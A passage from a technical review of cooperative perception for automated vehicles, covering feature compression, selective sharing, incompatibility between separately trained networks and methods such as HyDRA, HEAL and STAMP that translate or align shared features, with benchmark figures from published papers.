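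Gao and colleagues measured how much the task a network is trained for affects feature sharing. They converted features from different cars into a common format, defined by one reference network, and varied that network's task. A car that maps moving objects had a mean IoU of 0.675 on its own. Cooperation raised this to 0.723 when the reference network was trained on the same task, but lowered it to 0.235 when the reference network was trained to map the static parts of the scene. The conversion also loses information, but this cannot explain the whole drop, because cooperation gave 0.690 with a reference network trained to detect objects.

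Cell size limits how well a feature map can represent small objects. V2VNet's cells are about 62 cm wide, so two people standing close together can share one. The decoder in *Where2comm* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) outputs one box per cell, so it could report only one of two people sharing a cell. Features can still locate an object more precisely than an occupancy grid with cells of the same width, because the numbers in a cell can record where in the cell the laser points lay, and the decoder gives positions in metres.

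Resampling blurs small objects, as it does in occupancy grids. With an offset of half a cell in both directions, the pedestrian's value of 1.35 becomes about 0.34 in each of four cells. A decoder that processes neighbouring cells together can add these values up again, but a threshold applied to each cell separately cannot. Xu and colleagues kept V2X-ViT's maps at full resolution throughout fusion because they had found that losing fine features greatly harmed detection.

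Camera features have a further weakness, because the encoder has to estimate distance from the image. Mehr and colleagues' camera-only networks scored zero on pedestrians, traffic cones and bicycles, and the researchers attribute the pedestrian score to this distance estimation.

### Compression and quantisation

The simplest compressor reduces the number of channels. It multiplies the C numbers in each cell by a trained matrix to get a smaller set, which the receiver expands back to C numbers with another matrix. The receiver cannot recover any pattern that the first matrix maps to zero.

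Gao and colleagues tested this by reducing the shared format from 64 channels to 32 and 16. They found "only minor performance changes" on both OPV2V and V2V4Real. But a map of 128 × 128 cells with 16 channels still takes about 1 MB at 32 bits per number. Yazgan, Graf and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey on Intermediate Fusion Methods for Collaborative Perception* that, in earlier work, the attention network from OPV2V lost only about 3% when its developers compressed the features by a factor of 4,096.

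Other methods discard fine spatial detail. *WaveComm* (2026) splits the map into slow and sharp variations, much as JPEG does with a photograph, and relies on the slow ones. It describes the sharp ones as carrying edges, textures and contours but adding little for the bandwidth they use. This is reasonable for a car that covers dozens of cells, but it weakens the signal from a pedestrian who occupies only one. With the simplest wavelet, dropping the sharp variations replaces each block of four cells with its average, so a value of 1.35 in one cell becomes 0.34 if the other three are zero.

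Vector quantisation compresses the features further. Sender and receiver hold the same codebook, a numbered list of typical feature vectors. For each cell, the sender finds the nearest entry and transmits only its number. Zeng and colleagues use 64 entries, so a 64-channel cell takes six bits instead of 2,048. Lossless coding then gives the most frequent entries shorter codes.

Quantisation can remove weak evidence in the same way as a threshold. Suppose the two closest codebook entries have values of 0 and 3 in the person channel. The nearer value to 1.35 is 0, so Car A and Car B both send the entry with 0, and the sum is 0 instead of 2.7. Training favours entries that reproduce common features accurately, and half-hidden pedestrians are rare, so the codebook may have no entry close to their features. *DinoLink* (2026) uses residual quantisation, which encodes the remaining error with a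 second codebook, then encodes what is still left with further codebooks. An entry near 1.35 in the second codebook would restore the pedestrian, but the cars would have to send more bits.

V2X-DSC also uses the receiver's own features to reconstruct the sender's. Two cars on the same street have similar maps, so the sender shouldn't need to describe what the receiver already knows. If X is the sender's map and Y the receiver's, a theorem by Slepian and Wolf puts the minimum message for an exact copy at

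H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X; Y) bits,

where H(X) is the information in the sender's map and I(X; Y) is the part it shares with the receiver's. A sender can in principle reach this minimum without seeing Y. V2X-DSC does not compute these quantities. It trains a decompressor that takes both the message and the ego vehicle's map as input.

Zeng and colleagues added this codec to six earlier feature-sharing networks, and it made the messages between 400 and 950 times smaller. The table shows AP@0.7 before and after for three of them:

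| Network | DAIR-V2X | OPV2V | V2X-Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Cooper | 38.8 → 58.6 | 61.8 → 85.9 | 13.1 → 25.3 |
| CoBEVT | 40.0 → 45.6 | 76.8 → 84.8 | 15.6 → 23.6 |
| V2X-ViT | 50.0 → 50.6 | 81.8 → 84.2 | 24.1 → 24.9 |
| Message size | 8 MB → 11–16 KB | 16 MB → 17–30 KB | 8.6 MB → 16–20 KB |

With compression, AP@0.7 rose for all six networks on all three datasets. At looser thresholds, three of 36 results fell, by at most 1.2 points. Compression cannot add information about the street, so the gains must come from elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the receiver's own map helps to correct errors and that the small codebook filters out noise. The codec also adds trained layers at both ends, and F-Cooper, whose maximum rule had no trained parts, gained most. Zeng and colleagues did not test those layers with uncompressed features, so it is unclear how much accuracy the compression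 itself loses.

The receiver's map is little help in detecting the hidden pedestrian, because the ego vehicle has almost no information about the ground behind the van. I(X; Y) is therefore close to zero there, and the message has to carry all the evidence. If it carries too little, the decompressor may fill the cell with empty road, which is what usually lies between parked cars. V2X-Real includes pedestrians, but the published scores do not list them separately.

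### Sending only the confident cells

Most of a feature map describes empty ground, so a sender can save capacity by leaving it out. In Where2comm, the sender runs a decoder on its own map to get a confidence C_j for each cell, between 0 and 1. It then ranks the cells and sends the features of the highest-ranked ones until the message is full:

Z_j = M_j ⊙ F_j, where M_j is 1 for the selected cells and 0 elsewhere.

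Sending only the most confident cells brings back the threshold of late fusion. Car A's cell for the pedestrian has a confidence of 0.3, which would be high enough to send on an empty street. On a street full of parked cars, cells with a confidence of 0.9 may fill the message first. V2X-DSC sends a cell only if its predicted relevance exceeds an explicit cut-off, τ. *HydraCollab* (2026) still uses confidence maps to select what it calls reliable features.

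The cut-off can be much lower than a detector's, and a cell that passes it arrives as a full set of features instead of a box. How much is lost depends on the space available. Hu and colleagues tested one Where2comm network on DAIR-V2X with different limits. Their message sizes count only the features:

| Share of the map sent | Message | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ego vehicle alone) | – | 50.0 | 43.6 |
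| 0.04% | 2.7 KB | 51.0 | 39.1 |
| 0.8% | 49 KB | 51.0 | 39.1 |
| 2% | 134 KB | 53.5 | 40.7 |
| 5% | 0.3 MB | 58.5 | 44.5 |
| 24% | 1.5 MB | 63.5 | 48.8 |
| 100% | 6.4 MB | 63.7 | 48.9 |

Three quarters of the map added almost nothing to accuracy. But sharing 2% of the map or less barely improved AP@0.5 and made AP@0.7 worse than no cooperation. Results were better on simulated camera images in OPV2V, where the smallest messages raised AP@0.5 from 22.7 to 40.1 and the full map raised it to 47.1.

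Isolated cells may do harm because the decoder relies on the cells around them. Hu and colleagues found that smoothing the confidence map before selection, which brings in neighbouring cells, improved accuracy. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) describes a system that sends a coarse version of the whole map and adds detail only in selected regions. In one example scene, this system used a 2 KB message to find several clustered vehicles that were missed by a system that sent only selected regions.

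In Where2comm, cars can also request information they lack. Each car sends a request map R = 1 − C, which is high wherever the car is not confident that it has found an object. In a second round, the sender ranks its cells by C_j × R_i instead of C_j. If the ego vehicle's confidence behind the van is 0.1, the pedestrian's cell scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A parked car that both vehicles detect with 0.9 confidence scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the pedestrian now ranks above it. An object that only Car A sees clearly still ranks first, at 0.81. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy improved with up to three rounds, but each round requires another radio exchange. *WhisperNet* (2026) describes later systems in which the receiver likewise requests only the most critical features.

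Even after weak evidence arrives, fusion can reduce its influence. Where2comm multiplies each sender's attention weight by the sender's confidence, so the pedestrian's cell gets a third of the weight of a cell with a confidence of 0.9. This step raised AP@0.5 on OPV2V from 39.8 to 47.3, probably because most low-confidence features are noise, but it made no difference on V2X-Sim, another simulated dataset.

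The request map also contains Car A's confidence of 0.3 at the pedestrian's position, whether or not Car A sends the features. But the fusion layer uses that confidence only to weight the features it receives, so if Car A leaves the cell out, the weight applies to zeros.

### What the receiver can no longer do with the message

Engineers can check an object message field by field, but a feature message contains thousands or millions of numbers without names or units. Chen and colleagues describe the networks that produce these numbers as inherently opaque. Gao and colleagues display a feature map by averaging its channels into a grey image. This shows where the map is active, but not whether the cause is a pedestrian, a hedge or an error.

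The receiver can reject a box that is 30 m above the road or moves at 500 km/h, but a damaged feature value is harder to detect because it looks like any other number. Zhou and colleagues warn that even small disturbances can spread through the fusion network and lead to missed objects or false alarms.

The ego vehicle can run its decoder on Car A's map alone and get roughly the boxes that Car A would have found, or fewer if Car A sent only part of the map. To do this, it needs a decoder developed together with Car A's encoder, and the matching decompressor or codebook. If the manufacturer retrains the encoder, receivers may need a new decoder, and crash investigators would need the version that was running at the time of the crash.

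A common data format solves only part of this problem. *CoSafe* (2026), a system in which a roadside unit merges features from several cars, requires every car to use the same channels and grid. Their feature maps then line up cell by cell, but if the cars' networks were trained separately, the same channel can represent different things in each.

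## When neural features from different cars are incompatible

In most experiments on feature sharing, every car runs a copy of the same network. But manufacturers build their own networks for their own sensors, and features from separately built networks rarely match. Papers on the subject call this mismatch a domain gap.

### Why the features differ

*Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares the feature maps that two LiDAR detectors, PointPillars and VoxelNet, produced from the same scene. The maps differed in resolution, number of channels and overall pattern.

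Resolution depends on the cell size, the area the network covers and how much its later layers shrink the map. The 25th cell ahead of the car ends 10 m away on a grid of 0.4 m cells and 15 m away on a grid of 0.6 m cells. A receiver that has the dimensions of both grids can resample the sender's map, although this blurs small objects. Designers also choose the number of channels, which is how many numbers each cell holds. If the sender's cells hold 128 numbers and the receiver's decoder takes 64, the receiver has to drop or combine some of them and may lose information.

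Features also differ because of the sensors that produce them. *DATA* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of laser beams and the sensor's mounting height and angle as causes. In the DAIR-V2X dataset, the roadside LiDAR has 300 beams and the car's has 40, according to *An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Camera features differ even more from LiDAR features, because camera networks have to estimate the distances that a LiDAR measures.

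Two networks with the same design, settings and sensors can still produce incompatible features, because training does not determine which channel represents what. Let P rearrange the channels of a feature map, and let P⁻¹ restore their order. For any encoder E, decoder D and sensor data I,

D(E(I)) = (D ∘ P⁻¹)((P ∘ E)(I)).

The rearranged encoder and its matching decoder produce the same boxes as the original pair, so training does not favor either pair. With 64 channels, there are about 10⁸⁹ possible arrangements. Each training run starts from random numbers, which influence the arrangement it ends with. A decoder can also compensate for changes in scale and, in many designs, in sign, so these can vary between runs too.

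Such a difference can turn evidence for the hidden pedestrian into evidence against one. In the earlier example, Car A and Car B each send a value of 1.35 in the person channel, and the ego vehicle's decoder converts the sum into a score of 0.62. If Car A's network has learned the opposite sign, it sends −1.35. The two values then cancel, and the score falls to 0.1, the same as for an empty cell.

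Xu and colleagues observed a related reversal between PointPillars and VoxelNet. When they added up the absolute values of all channels in each cell, objects had relatively low totals on the PointPillars map and high totals on the VoxelNet map.

Software updates can make previously compatible features incompatible. Even cars from one company may run different versions of its detector, as Xu and colleagues point out. If the company retrains an encoder from scratch, the new features may be arranged differently from the old ones, even if the car's own bounding boxes improve. Continuing to train the existing network probably changes the features less. Updating the receiving car can cause the same problem, because a module that translates other cars' features for its old decoder may not work with the new one.

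### What a mismatch costs

Xu and colleagues measured the loss on V2XSet, a simulated dataset with cars and roadside units. The ego vehicle always used the same PointPillars network. The senders used either that network, a PointPillars network with different settings, or SECOND, another LiDAR detector. The table shows AP@0.7:

| Method | Same network | PointPillars, different settings | SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|
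| Ego vehicle alone | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.402 |
| Boxes | 0.602 | 0.517 | 0.528 |
| Features, V2X-ViT | 0.712 | 0.267 | 0.345 |
| Features, V2X-ViT trained further on mixed networks | 0.712 | 0.486 | 0.648 |
| Features, V2X-ViT with a translator (MPDA) | 0.734 | 0.576 | 0.733 |

Without adaptation, mismatched features made the ego vehicle worse at detection than it was alone. The senders' networks scored 0.701 and 0.770 when every car used the same one, so they were not poor detectors. The other PointPillars network caused a larger loss than SECOND, even though it shared the ego vehicle's basic design. Xu and colleagues suggest that its different cell size and detection range made adaptation harder. Further training on mixed networks helped, but the result with the other PointPillars network was still worse than sharing boxes.

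### HyDRA: the same design, trained separately

Declaring a network's design and settings before sharing features is not enough to make the features compatible, as *HyDRA* (Song, Kang and Ahn, 2026) shows. In its experiment on V2X-Real, the ego vehicle received data from three senders. All four networks had the same PointPillars design and training dataset, but the team trained one sender's network jointly with the ego vehicle's and the other two separately.

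| Method | AP@0.3 | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from all senders | 0.422 | 0.364 | 0.238 |
| Boxes from all senders | 0.503 | 0.413 | 0.245 |
| HyDRA | 0.583 | 0.477 | 0.306 |

Sharing features from all senders did worse than sharing boxes at every threshold, even though one sender was fully compatible. In another test on the same dataset, the ego vehicle alone had an AP@0.5 of 0.385, so plain feature fusion was probably worse than no cooperation at this threshold.

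The separately trained networks were also trained for a different task. They learned to detect objects from one position, while the jointly trained networks learned to combine features. Song and colleagues did not test which difference caused the mismatch. They retrained the separate network twice from new random starts and found the same incompatibility, but they trained it to detect objects from one position each time. The experiment therefore shows that declared settings cannot guarantee a match, but not that two networks trained separately for cooperation would also fail to match.

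HyDRA tests compatibility by running the sender's features through the ego vehicle's decoder:

1. The sender transmits its feature map and its own boxes. The ego vehicle passes the map through its fusion network and decoder without adding its own features.
2. The ego vehicle matches the decoded boxes with the sender's boxes using the Hungarian algorithm, and keeps pairs with an IoU above 0.2. Each pair gets a quality of q = √(IoU × e^(−|c − c′|)), where c and c′ are the two confidence scores. A decoded box with no match gets 0.
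3. The ego vehicle ranks the decoded boxes by confidence and calculates a version of average precision in which each box counts as q instead of simply right or wrong.

For a pair with an IoU of 0.8 and scores of 0.9 and 0.7, q is about 0.81. Suppose the sender reports four cars, and the decoded boxes, in order of confidence, have q values of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0. The running averages are 0.8, 0.8, 0.77 and 0.58. Multiplying each average by a quarter of its box's q and adding the results gives about 0.45.

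In the experiment, jointly trained senders scored 0.51 on average, while separately trained senders averaged no more than 0.01. The lowest score for a jointly trained sender was 0.236 and the highest for a separately trained one was 0.166, so any threshold between these values separated the two groups.

The ego vehicle fuses the features of senders that pass the test. It uses only the boxes of senders that fail, and merges them with the boxes decoded from the fused features. HyDRA also corrects these senders' estimated positions before merging. This raised AP@0.7 to 0.306, nearly 25% higher than the score from sharing boxes from all senders. No network needed retraining, and the test took 9.4 milliseconds per sender per frame.

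The test needs objects that both vehicles detect. HyDRA decides after one frame if there are at least ten; otherwise, it combines scores from up to ten frames and uses the sender's boxes in the meantime. When the test was limited to one shared object, it wrongly rejected 42% of compatible senders after a single frame, but only 3% after ten frames. A wrong rejection loses the benefit of shared features but does not let incompatible ones into the fusion network. HyDRA stores its decision, so a car that kept decisions between journeys would have to repeat the test after a software update.

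The method has several limits:

- All cars must use the same detection area, cell size and number of channels. Song and colleagues tested only LiDAR networks.
- A passing score means that the ego vehicle can decode the features, not that fusing them will help. The test also relies on a good decoder and reliable boxes from the sender.
- Senders transmit full feature maps during the test, and compatible ones continue to do so afterwards. On V2X-Real, a map takes about 9 MB, or 0.7 seconds at 100 megabits per second.
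- The threshold may need adjusting for other conditions, although the range that worked on V2X-Real also worked on OPV2V.

The test also leaves out anything the sender's detector discarded. Car A could pass because the ego vehicle decodes parked cars correctly, even if it misreads the weak trace of the pedestrian. If Car A fails, the ego vehicle gets only Car A's boxes, which again omit the pedestrian.

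### Translating features for one receiver

Translation could preserve that trace by converting Car A's features into a form the ego vehicle's decoder can use. MPDA, the translator from *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception*, runs in the ego vehicle. It first converts the sender's feature map to the ego vehicle's grid and number of channels. An attention layer then compares the converted map with the ego vehicle's own features and adjusts the map's values.

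During training, a classifier tries to identify whether a map came from the ego vehicle or a sender. The translator learns to make the two indistinguishable while keeping the detection error low:

loss = detection error + 0.1 × classification error.

The classifier's training signal is reversed before it reaches the translator, so the translator learns to increase the classification error. The receiver's manufacturer trains the translator together with the fusion network. This requires labelled scenes with features from both cars, but not knowledge of the sender's design or parameters.

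*One is Plenty* (Xia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces PolyInter, which reduces the work needed to add a new sender. One interpreter for the ego vehicle is trained on several kinds of senders. Each new sender then needs training only for a resizer and a "prompt", a set of numbers added to the feature map. For each of the ego vehicle's channels, the interpreter combines all the sender's channels, weighted by their similarity to it. This can match up channels that are in a different order, but the weights are always positive, so later layers have to correct a reversed sign.

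On the simulated OPV2V data, PolyInter improved AP@0.7 by up to 11.1% over earlier interpreters. Training only 1.4% of its parameters for a new sender gave comparable results. The receiver's manufacturer still needs examples of the new sender's features to train the prompt.

### Sharing a decoder or feature space

Lu and colleagues take the opposite approach in HEAL and adapt the sender. An initial group of cars trains an encoder, a fusion network U and a decoder D together. They then fix U and D, and each new manufacturer trains its own encoder E to minimise

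error(D(U(E(I))), labels).

The new encoder must produce features that the fixed networks can decode. The manufacturer can train the encoder on its own labelled recordings from single cars, so the company does not have to disclose the encoder or record scenes with competitors' cars. Training took three hours for each new type, while training four types together with an earlier method took more than a day.

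On OPV2V-H, which adds more sensor types to OPV2V, Lu and colleagues combined two LiDAR networks and two camera networks. AP@0.7 was 0.606 for the ego vehicle alone, 0.685 with shared boxes and 0.813 with HEAL. Without the alignment step, HEAL's fusion network scored 0.662.

The drawback is that every manufacturer has to change its encoder or run a second one for cooperation. *GT-Space* (Wang, Xu and Tan, 2026) warns that retraining an encoder for cooperation may reduce a car's accuracy when it drives alone.

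*Faster-HEAL* (Maleki and Radha, 2026) leaves the sender's encoder unchanged. On the receiver's side, it trains a small aligner, a prompt and the part of the fusion network that estimates where objects are. A full prompt for a map with 64 channels and 128 × 256 cells would have about 2.1 million numbers. Faster-HEAL builds the prompt from eight sets of three short lists, one list for each dimension of the map, which takes 8 × (64 + 128 + 256) = 3,584 numbers. In the paper's experiments, Faster-HEAL reached an AP@0.7 of 0.857, compared with 0.845 for HEAL. The new car's manufacturer has to provide features for labelled scenes but does not have to share its network.

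On the road, the sender identifies its type, for example by its sensor and encoder. The ego vehicle then selects the matching prompt and sends back the aligner. Maleki and Radha expect only a slight loss of accuracy if the sender's parameters have changed since training. HyDRA's results suggest the loss could be much larger after retraining from scratch, because separately trained networks of the same design scored almost as low as networks of different designs. A slight loss is more plausible after small updates to an existing network.

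GT-Space builds its common feature space from labels instead of from one group's network. An encoder converts the position, size, heading and class of each labelled object into features and places them in the cells the object covers. For each type of car, a small network called a projector learns to convert the car's features F into the common features F_GT by minimising the distance ‖F_GT − projector(F)‖. The cars' encoders and decoders stay unchanged, and a common fusion network combines the projected maps. Wang and colleagues train the fusion network on pairs of different sensors or designs so it can handle many combinations. They report higher detection accuracy than earlier methods on two simulated datasets and one real one.

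This space can represent only what the labels describe. If the labels cover only vehicles, the projector learns to remove the pedestrian. If they include pedestrians, a weak trace of the pedestrian can produce a value between those for an empty cell and a pedestrian, so the trace does not have to pass a threshold before fusion.

### Generating features and adapting on the road

GenComm, which Song and colleagues include in their tests, replaces the sender's features instead of translating them directly. The sender reduces its 64-channel map to a two-channel message, 32 times smaller, that preserves cues about where things are. The receiver then uses a diffusion model, a generative network, to create a full feature map from the message. The sender needs a trained compressor and the receiver a trained generator, and Song and colleagues note that unseen types of car require more training. Like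 V2X-DSC's decompressor, the generator may fill in empty road where the message has little evidence.

*You Share Beliefs, I Adapt* (Si, Javanmardi and Tsukada, 2025) describes PHCP, a system that trains the translator after the cars meet. The sender first transmits both features and boxes for up to ten frames. The ego vehicle uses the boxes as labels to train a small adapter until its own decoder produces similar boxes from the sender's features. After that, the sender transmits only features. The manufacturers do not have to exchange data or train anything together beforehand.

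In tests on 16 OPV2V scenarios, PointPillars and SECOND networks had an average AP@0.7 of 0.530 when they shared features directly and 0.859 with PHCP. When all cars used the same network, the scores were 0.931 for PointPillars and 0.905 for SECOND.

The adaptation took 1.5 to 2.4 seconds, depending on the number of frames. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle travels 21 to 33 m in that time, so it would reach the pedestrian 15 m ahead before the adaptation finished. The vehicle needs to start adapting earlier or use the sender's boxes until the adapter is ready. The adapter also learns the sender's mistakes, so if Car A's boxes omit the pedestrian, it learns to treat the weak trace as background. Si and colleagues found that changing the confidence threshold for these labels made little difference, but their dataset has labels only for vehicles, so they did not test this on pedestrians.

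The requirements for adding a new type of sender differ as follows:

| Method | What has to be trained | Who trains it | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPDA | translator and fusion network | receiver's manufacturer | labelled scenes with both cars' features |
| PolyInter | prompt and resizer | receiver's manufacturer | labelled scenes with the new car's features |
| HEAL | encoder | new car's manufacturer | its own labelled recordings |
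| Faster-HEAL | aligner, prompt and object estimator | receiver's side | labelled scenes with the new car's features |
| GT-Space | projector | new car's manufacturer, or whoever has its encoder | labelled scenes and their label features |
| PHCP | adapter | receiving car, on the road | up to ten frames of features and boxes from the sender |

### The repairs compared on real roads

Song and colleagues tested several of these methods on V2X-Real, along with CodeFilling, in which senders transmit the index numbers of codebook entries instead of features. In one test, two of the three senders used different designs, SECOND and VoxelNet. In the other, two had the ego vehicle's design but were trained separately. HyDRA's test specified which senders every repair method should translate.

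| Method | Different designs, AP@0.7 | Separate training, AP@0.7 | Pedestrians, different designs, AP@0.3 | Pedestrians, separate training, AP@0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.232 | 0.245 | 0.433 | 0.335 |
| MPDA | 0.305 | 0.297 | 0.379 | 0.378 |
| HEAL | 0.326 | 0.275 | 0.412 | 0.291 |
| GenComm | 0.331 | 0.290 | 0.360 | 0.311 |
| CodeFilling | 0.263 | 0.330 | 0.348 | 0.375 |
| HyDRA | 0.335 | 0.306 | 0.442 | 0.371 |

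When the cars' models had different designs, HyDRA translated no features and still did about as well as GenComm and HEAL. When the models were trained separately, CodeFilling did better than HyDRA, so translating incompatible features can be more accurate than replacing them with boxes. HEAL also had a slightly higher AP@0.7 than HyDRA on OPV2V in both tests.

For pedestrians, translation did not consistently beat sharing boxes. When the cars' models had different designs, sharing boxes detected pedestrians better than any of the four repair methods. When the models were trained separately, MPDA and CodeFilling did better than boxes, but HEAL and GenComm did worse. A pedestrian covers only a few cells, so small conversion errors may remove much of the evidence. These scores use an IoU threshold of 0.3; at 0.7, every method scored below 0.01.

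### Whether a common feature standard is realistic

The main argument for a common standard is that it reduces the number of translators manufacturers need. Suppose five manufacturers each have three versions of their network on the road. If each of the 15 versions needs a separate translator for each of the other 14, the total is 210, and adding another version requires 30 more. With a common feature space, each version needs one projector, or two if it converts features both to and from the common format, as STAMP's adapters do.

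Lu and colleagues also argue that a fixed decoder protects commercial secrets, because manufacturers can train their encoders privately. Wang and colleagues see labels as a neutral basis for a standard, since the result does not depend on one manufacturer's network.

Xia and colleagues object that converting features to a common format and then to the receiver's format loses information twice. GT-Space avoids the second conversion by giving all cars a common fusion network and decoder, but manufacturers would then have to accept that network's output. Xia and colleagues also point out that perception networks are critical to safety and closely tied to the rest of the driving system, so they are hard to replace or retrain. Maleki and Radha add that manufacturers are usually unwilling to share parameters or modify their own networks. Si and colleagues doubt that any method that requires training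 in advance can keep up with new sensors and designs.

A feature standard would also be harder to maintain than the existing message formats for objects, because a common feature space depends on a particular trained network and the classes in its training labels. Adding a class, such as electric scooters, could require retraining the common network and then every projector or encoder that works with it. Standardising only the grid and the number of channels would be easier, and HyDRA already requires this, but it would not give the channels a common meaning.

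Experiments have shown that a common feature space can work technically, but in each one a single research team had access to all the networks, so the results are little evidence of whether manufacturers would adopt one. Yazgan and colleagues found that most feature-sharing methods had been tested only with identical sensors, although sensors differ between manufacturers.

HyDRA lets cars cooperate without agreeing on what the channels mean, but it depends on meeting compatible cars. Both of its V2X-Real tests included a sender trained jointly with the ego vehicle. Suppose 10% of connected cars are compatible with the ego vehicle, and three random ones are nearby. The probability that at least one is compatible is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If none are, HyDRA can only merge boxes.

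## Task misalignment: when one car's output is not what another car can use

When two cars' features are incompatible, HyDRA falls back on boxes, which works only if both cars produce them. Suppose Car A detects objects, Car B produces an occupancy grid, and the ego vehicle's planner needs a semantic map. The rules for merging finished results cannot combine Car A's boxes with Car B's grid, because each rule handles only one kind of output. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes with each other, and the Bayes filter adds values for the same grid cell.

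Three papers from largely the same research group describe this problem, each to motivate another method. STAMP (Gao and colleagues, January 2025) calls late fusion "not viable" between models with different tasks. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, July 2025) names the problem "task misalignment", with the example that a receiver cannot directly fuse an occupancy grid with boxes. It leaves room for a solution, since it says only that such outputs need additional processing before fusion. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, October 2025) says more cautiously that grids, boxes and BEV maps are not always compatible.

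Developers build most cooperative systems for one task, so these systems don't have to merge outputs made for different tasks. Huang and colleagues note that moving such a system to another task requires retraining the whole model. According to *CoDS* (2026), few cooperative systems handle both object detection and top-down maps, and most of those process the two tasks separately. Message standards don't help much, since a car that produces only a lane map has nothing to put in ETSI's Collective Perception Message.

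### Where outputs differ

Two cars' outputs can differ in their type, their list of classes, the area and resolution they cover, and the threshold for reporting something.

A difference in type is easy to notice, because software that expects a list of boxes will reject a grid. In their July paper, Gao and colleagues contrast such obvious failures with "silent failures", which reduce performance without causing an error. Differences in classes, resolution or threshold can easily cause silent failures, because the message still has the expected format.

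A receiver can easily convert fine classes into coarser ones. If a sender gives an object a probability of 0.5 for "car" and 0.3 for "truck", a receiver that uses only the class "vehicle" can add them to get 0.8. But a receiver that needs separate probabilities for cars and trucks can't get them from 0.8 for "vehicle" without guessing. A missing class is more dangerous. A detector trained on OPV2V reports only vehicles, so its output contains no information about pedestrians. A receiver that takes this to mean there are no pedestrians will treat the gap between two parked cars as clear, even if someone is standing there.

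Differences in grid resolution cause a similar problem. If the sender's cells are 0.8 m wide and the receiver's are 0.4 m, an object in an occupied sender cell could be in any of four receiver cells. Now suppose the sender has the smaller cells, and the four that make up one receiver cell each have an occupancy probability of 0.3. If all four values come from one possible object, the larger cell should also get 0.3. If they come from four independent objects, it should get 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76. The receiver cannot tell from the grid which case applies. It also has to mark ground outside the sender's grid as "unknown".

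Thresholds matter when one car sends boxes and another sends probabilities. Suppose Car B sends a grid cell with a probability of 0.3 for the pedestrian behind the van, up from a prior of 0.1. Car A also estimates 0.3 but sends no box, because its threshold is 0.5. If the ego vehicle treats the missing box as "unknown", the merged probability stays at 0.3. If it converts the missing box into an occupancy probability of 0.05, the merged probability falls to 0.17, because it has counted Car A's weak evidence for a pedestrian as evidence against one.

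### Converting boxes, grids and maps

Drawing a box onto a grid takes only geometry. On a grid of 0.4 m cells, a car 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide measures 11.25 by 4.75 cells. If the box lines up with the grid and starts at the corner of a cell, it touches 12 × 5 = 60 cells, which cover 9.6 m² compared with the car's 8.55 m². If it starts partway through a cell, it can touch up to 13 × 6 = 78 cells, or 12.5 m². The receiver can instead mark only cells whose centres lie inside the box, which keeps the marked area closer to the car's but can leave the car's edges in cells marked as empty.

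The receiver can also include the box's uncertainty. For a cell near one side of the box,

p(occupied) = P × Φ(d/σ),

where P is the probability that the object exists, d is the distance of the cell's centre inside the edge (negative if it is outside), σ is the standard deviation of the box's position, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With P = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 m, a cell 0.2 m inside the edge gets 0.59 and one 0.2 m outside gets 0.31. This leaves out the chance that something else occupies the cell.

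To convert a grid back into boxes, the receiver groups neighbouring occupied cells and fits a rectangle around each group. This works for an isolated car, whose 60 cells give a box of 4.8 by 2.0 m that has an IoU of 0.89 with the original. It works less well for a pedestrian 0.6 m square, because the fitted box is 0.8 or 1.2 m wide depending on where the pedestrian stands relative to the grid, which gives an IoU of 0.56 or 0.25.

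Two parked cars that touch bumper to bumper form a single patch about 9 m long and 1.9 m wide. A box around the patch has an IoU of 0.5 with each car, so under AP@0.7 the receiver has one false alarm and two missed cars. If the sender marks every cell that a car touches, cars less than 0.4 m apart also merge into one patch, and cars between 0.4 m and 0.8 m apart may do so. A network could learn to split long patches into typical car lengths, but a 9 m patch could also be a lorry. The patch also has no class, and its shape doesn't show which end is the front.

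Semantic maps convert into occupancy grids more easily. The receiver adds the probabilities of all classes that block the road. If a cell has 0.4 for "pedestrian", 0.5 for "road" and 0.1 for "vegetation", its occupancy probability is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. This works only if the map has a class for every kind of obstacle, and it may not have one for rubble on the road.

A bounding box cannot properly represent a lane. If a lane 3.5 m wide turns through 90° with a radius of 20 m, about 60% of even the tightest rectangle around it is ground outside the lane. A planner that treats boxes as obstacles would also plan a path that avoids the lane.

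| From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | occupancy grid | possible for reported objects; all other cells are unknown |
| Boxes | semantic map | possible for the reported classes; impossible for roads and lanes |
| Occupancy grid | boxes | lossy; neighbouring objects merge, and the class is missing |
| Occupancy grid | semantic map | impossible, except that free cells rule out obstacles |
| Semantic map | occupancy grid | possible if the classes cover all obstacles |
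| Semantic map | boxes | lossy for vehicles and people; impossible for roads and lanes |

STAMP's verdict of "not viable" is therefore too strong for drawing boxes onto a grid, but correct for turning lanes into boxes.

### Translating features between tasks

STAMP translates features instead of results, so each car can keep its own decoder and its own task. The system uses a common "protocol" format, which a reference network P defines. Each car i has two small networks, an adapter φ_i and a reverter ψ_i:

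1. Car i converts its features into the protocol format, F_iP = φ_i(F_i), and sends them.
2. Car j converts them into its own format, F_ij = ψ_j(F_iP).
3. Car j fuses F_ij with its own features and runs its own decoder, which may produce boxes or a map.

The adapter and reverter change the map's resolution by interpolation, its number of channels with simple convolutions, and its content with three larger convolutional layers. A pair takes up about 1 MB. Adding a car took 2.36 GPU-hours of training on average, compared with 17.07 for existing methods.

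Gao and colleagues train each pair on K scenes for which they have both the car's features and the protocol network's. Part of the loss compares features directly:

L_φ = (1/K) Σ ‖φ_i(F_i) − F_P‖

L_ψ = (1/K) Σ (‖ψ_i(F_P) − F_i‖ + ‖ψ_i(φ_i(F_i)) − F_i‖)

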